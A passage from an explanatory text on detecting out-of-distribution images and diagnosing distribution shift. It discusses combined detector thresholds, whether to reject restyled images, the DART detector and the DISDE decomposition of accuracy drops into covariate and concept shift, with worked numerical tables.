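When each score's rate is 5%, the combined rate is 10% if the two scores never flag the same image and 5% if they always flag the same ones. If both flag the same image 2% of the time, the combined rate is 8%. The operator can count these overlaps among the held-out images and adjust the thresholds. Without enough images for that, setting each rate to 2.5% is safe, because the combined rate then can't exceed 5%.

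A separate g threshold for each predicted class would help classes with naturally short feature vectors. But 2,000 images spread over ten classes leave 200 per class, and 2.5% of 200 is only five images.

What an alarm means also depends on how common each kind of image is. The next table describes 10,000 images from a garden camera, with independent thresholds at 2.5% each. The detection rates for blurred images and new classes are invented.

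| Reading | Familiar (9,600) | Blurred, known class (300) | New class (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 9,126 | 90 | 25 |
| Only g low | 234 | 120 | 15 |
| Only h low | 234 | 30 | 35 |
| Both low | 6 | 60 | 25 |

Of the 299 images with only a low h, 35 show a new class, so a person who checks them all will find a new class in about one image in nine. When both scores are low, something is almost certainly unusual, although blur is still more likely than a new class. This assumes that the scores are independent. If both thresholds flagged the same 1% of familiar images, the last row would contain 96 of them instead of six, and more than half of its images would be ordinary.

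An operator can build such a table from real images by running labelled examples of each kind through the classifier. The table would show whether a low g mostly means blur in that network.

### Whether to reject restyled images of known classes

Researchers disagree about what to do when the style is new but the class is known. Some want the classifier to handle such images and the detector to flag only new classes, which is also the aim of full-spectrum tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains*, give the example of a classifier that learns to recognize dogs and elephants from photographs, paintings and cartoons. When it receives sketches, it should recognize the dogs and elephants, and the detector should flag only the sketches of houses and people.

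The SODIUM method first trains a model to separate an image's content from its style. The model then gives the same content a random new style, and the classifier's training penalizes any difference between the features of the two versions. To prepare the classifier for new classes, SODIUM also blends the content of two known classes and trains the classifier to give the blended images a different score.

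If this training worked perfectly, a sketch and a photograph with the same content would have the same g and h, so the operator could no longer use g to notice a dirty lens.

Hsu et al. and Tian et al. instead count every restyled image as OOD. Averly and Chao argue in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) that the decision should depend on the classifier. A detector should accept every image that the classifier labels correctly and reject every image that it mislabels. It should therefore always reject images of new classes, but whether it should accept a sketch of a dog depends on the classifier.

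The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP. It gives the percentage of restyled images that each classifier labelled correctly and the percentage that an MSP detector accepted. The detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Restyled images | ResNet-50, correct | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, correct | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
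| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |

Rejecting all of ImageNet-R would discard CLIP's correct answers for 61% of the images, and accepting all of it would accept wrong answers for the other 39%. With ResNet-50, the detector at its usual threshold still accepts 71.6% of ImageNet-R, but the model classifies only 36.2% of the images correctly, so at least 35% of the images are accepted with wrong answers.

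Averly and Chao tested five detectors on several classifiers. MSP was generally best at separating correct from incorrect answers, for both ordinary and restyled images, but no detector was consistently best at detecting images from new classes. Mistakes on restyled images were easier to detect when the classifier made fewer of them.

They also suggest an easy improvement to the threshold. Operators usually set it to accept 95% of all familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Misclassified images tend to have lower scores, so accepting 95% of only the correctly classified ones allows a higher threshold. With ResNet-50, this made all five detectors better at rejecting new classes, and MSP improved the most. Most of the additional familiar images that the higher threshold rejects are ones the classifier got wrong.

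Anthony and colleagues object to treating a correct label as sufficient. They note that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed, because an artefact can hide or distort what a doctor needs to see. A classifier may still be right by chance, just as a coin toss between malignant and benign would be right half the time. Averly and Chao's rule would accept those lucky answers, even though nobody could justify them from the image.

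The objection is strongest when it concerns single images. An operator can avoid most of the problem by judging groups of similar images, such as all those with moderate blur. If people can't recognize the class in most of a group's images, the operator should reject the group, however many answers happen to be correct. If people can, the decision depends on the classifier's accuracy. At 92%, its answers may be good enough to keep, while at 60% the classifier needs retraining or the images need restoring. This policy still discards some correct answers, but it avoids accepting a group because of lucky guesses.

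### Following a change that affects every class

If the classifier's familiarity score is usually about 10 for dogs and 6 for foxes, a threshold of 8 separates them well. If fog in the garden lowers every score by 5, dogs score about 5 and foxes about 1, so a detector with the old threshold flags all of them. The gap between the two animals is still about 4, so a threshold of 3 would now separate them.

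Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, use this idea in a detector called DART. It works on a stream of unlabelled images that arrive in batches, without retraining the classifier or using its training data. DART keeps two average feature vectors, or prototypes, one for images that seem to show known classes and one for images that seem to show new ones:

1. In the first batch, DART computes the MSP of every image and divides the images into two groups. It uses Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that puts the group averages as far apart as possible, allowing for the groups' sizes. The average features of each group become the first prototypes.
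2. In each later batch, DART measures an image's distance to both prototypes. Its score is the distance to the "new" prototype divided by the sum of the two distances. An image at a distance of 3 from the "known" prototype and 9 from the "new" one scores 9/12 = 0.75.
3. Otsu's method divides the batch again, this time by these scores. DART leaves out extreme images and moves each prototype part of the way towards the average of its new group.
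4. Every few batches, DART checks whether the prototypes have changed places. It swaps them if the "known" prototype is more than twice as far as the other from the average of the images that MSP considers known, and also points in a less similar direction.

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores. In Lee and colleagues' examples, noise made known and new classes harder to separate in the late layers, and blur made them harder to separate in the early layers, so no single layer was reliable for both.

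The experiment applied 15 types of damage at the highest severity to images from both known and new classes. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 each had five sets of new classes. The table shows average AUROCs in percent.

| Detector | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 61.6 |
| ODIN | 81.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 64.5 |
| ViM | 87.6 | 30.3 | 75.6 | 62.9 |
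| OODD (also learns from the stream) | 86.9 | 73.7 | 91.9 | 83.6 |
| DART | 96.1 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 77.7 |

On damaged ImageNet images, DART leads the next-best detector by nine points. At a threshold that accepts 95% of images from known classes, it wrongly accepts 19% of images from new classes, compared with 59% for ODIN. ViM, which relies on statistics of the clean training images, does much worse than chance. On CIFAR-100, OODD has a higher AUROC than DART for both clean and damaged images, but DART needs less memory and computation.

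DART did worse on ImageNet-O, a set of new classes chosen to be difficult, than its averages suggest. With damaged images, its AUROC was only 66.6%, about one point above OODD's. At the highest severity, some pictures of known classes may be unrecognizable, so it isn't clear that a detector should accept all of them.

DART works best when the new images are similar to each other. In tests on clean images with a ResNet-50, it scored between 91% and 95% when each batch mixed two sets of new classes, but 68% when each batch mixed all five. One average can't represent nature photographs, textures and street scenes equally well. Mixing types of image damage caused less trouble. With all 15 types in every batch, DART scored 92.7%, slightly above ODIN's 92.2%.

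The main tests also used equal numbers of known and new images, but a garden camera may go for days without seeing a fox. Otsu's method divides a batch into two groups even if it contains only dogs, so the "new" prototype could drift towards unusual dogs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very uneven batches can make the prototypes unstable. They report that DART stays reliable with as little as 1% new images, provided it finds good prototypes early.

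An operator could use DART instead of a fixed threshold to detect new classes when the weather or the camera changes. Labels are still needed to check whether the classifier's answers are correct in the new conditions.

### Splitting a rise in errors

No detector can reveal a new labelling rule from images alone, so the operator needs to have some recent images labelled from time to time. These labels also help to explain why accuracy has fallen. Suppose half of a camera's images were once taken in daytime and half at dusk, with error rates of 5% and 20% respectively. Later, 80% are taken at dusk, and the error rate at dusk has risen to 30%.

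| | Day: share | Day: error | Dusk: share | Dusk: error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 5% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| After | 20% | 5% | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| New shares, old errors | 20% | 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Old shares, new errors | 50% | 5% | 50% | 30% | 17.5% |

The overall error has risen by 12.5 percentage points, from 12.5% to 25%. The change in shares is a covariate shift, and the higher error at dusk counts here as concept shift. If we change the shares first, the error rises to 17% and then to 25%, which assigns 4.5 points to covariate shift and 8 to concept shift. If we change the error rates first, it rises to 17.5% and then to 25%, which assigns 7.5 points to covariate shift and 5 to concept shift.

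Both calculations are correct. They differ by three points because the two changes reinforce each other. The share of pictures taken at dusk rose by 30 percentage points, and the error rate on dusk pictures rose by ten points. The data don't determine which change those three points should be attributed to.

Calling the higher error at dusk a concept shift also assumes that dusk pictures look the same as before. If they have become darker, part of the increase is a covariate shift within the group. Using smaller groups reduces this problem but requires more labels. With 100 labelled dusk pictures, a 30% error rate has a margin of about nine points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from the old 20%.

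### A shared distribution for the comparison

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method called DISDE that fixes the order and also deals with images that occur in only one of the two periods. It compares the old and new error rates on a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. If p is an input's old probability and q its new one, its weight is proportional to

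p × q / (p + q)

For daytime pictures this is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.143, and for dusk pictures 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.308. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 31.7% and 68.3%. DISDE then goes from the old situation to the new one in three steps:

| Step | Overall error | Increase | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares to shared weights, old errors | 12.5% to 15.2% | 2.7 | Covariate |
| Old errors to new errors, shared weights | 15.2% to 22.1% | 6.8 | Concept |
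| Shared weights to new shares, new errors | 22.1% to 25% | 2.9 | Covariate |

The method assigns about 5.7 points to covariate shift and 6.8 to concept shift, and both values lie between the results of the two simple orders. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the shared distribution can be chosen in more than one way, and that the division between the two covariate steps can be somewhat arbitrary. They also mention an alternative based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages over all possible orders. In the example, that gives 6 points to covariate shift and 6.5 to concept shift, but they say the existing version doesn't address inputs that occur in only one period.

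DISDE gives zero weight to inputs that appear in only one period, because either p or q is zero for them, so they don't affect the concept step. If foxes appear only in the later period, DISDE counts all the errors they cause as covariate shift, whereas Tian and colleagues would call them concept shift. An operator who uses both methods therefore has to look at the new inputs before choosing a response. DISDE can't be used if the two periods share no inputs.

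Photographs are too varied to count individually, so DISDE trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones by their features. An image gets a large weight if this classifier assigns a substantial probability to its being from the other group.

### A case with satellite photographs

Cai and colleagues used DISDE to find out why DANN, a method designed to cope with distribution shift, had failed at recognizing how people use land or buildings in satellite photographs. The training pictures dated from before 2013, while the test pictures dated from 2016 or later and had a different mix of world regions. One network had ordinary training, and the other was trained with DANN, which also uses unlabelled new pictures and is meant to make their features indistinguishable from those of the old ones.

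| Part of the drop in accuracy | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More of the harder pictures among those common to both periods | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Different labels for pictures with similar features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Pictures that were rare or absent in training | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

In the ordinary network, the whole drop in accuracy came from a change in the features. DANN removed most of that drop but introduced another of almost the same size, so it was no more accurate on the recent pictures. Making old and new pictures look alike to the network apparently gave similar features to some pictures that needed different labels.

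DISDE measured the change in labels given each network's features, not the original pixels, so the same pictures produce a covariate shift in one network and a concept shift in the other. If style and class are related, methods that remove style from the features may also remove information the network needs to predict the label.

### Choosing a remedy and the next images to label

Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each part of the drop. If the harder familiar inputs have become more common, giving them more weight in training may help. If the labels have changed for similar inputs, the classifier needs new labels or additional information. If the drop comes from inputs that were rare in training, the remedy is to collect more of them.

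Their tests on census data support this only roughly. A model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed most of the drop to a change in labels for similar people. The researchers had deliberately left out education, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. Most of the drop came from people who were rare in training, which suggests collecting more data, but reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

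Large concept shifts may be less common in photographs than in census and traffic data. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE to data of the latter kind in a collection of tests called WhyShift, described in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They examined 169 pairs of training and test populations where accuracy fell by more than eight points. Concept shift caused over half of the drop in most pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction, 87% according to its results). For example, when a model trained to predict incomes in California was tested on data from Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and concept shift accounted for 89% of that.

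Liu and colleagues think the reason is missing information, such as local economic conditions that the census doesn't record. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so they expect strong concept shift in images only if the labels are very unreliable. If an image classifier shows a large concept shift, it makes sense to check first whether the labelling instructions have changed, whether people can still recognize the damaged images, and whether the features have lost important information.

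The same paper proposes a way to decide where new labels would be most useful. The method trains one model on the old data and one on the new, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and uses a small decision tree to find the inputs where their predictions differ most. For income prediction in California and Puerto Rico, these inputs included college-educated people in business and education jobs. With photographs, the tree could use properties such as the time of day, the camera or the predicted class.

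The four combinations of g and h can also serve as groups, because DISDE works with any summary of the input in place of the full image. The operator can label a random sample from each combination, compare its error rate with the old one, and weight the results by how common each combination is. Labelling only the flagged images would require fewer labels, but it would miss errors among the images with high g and high h, which are not flagged.
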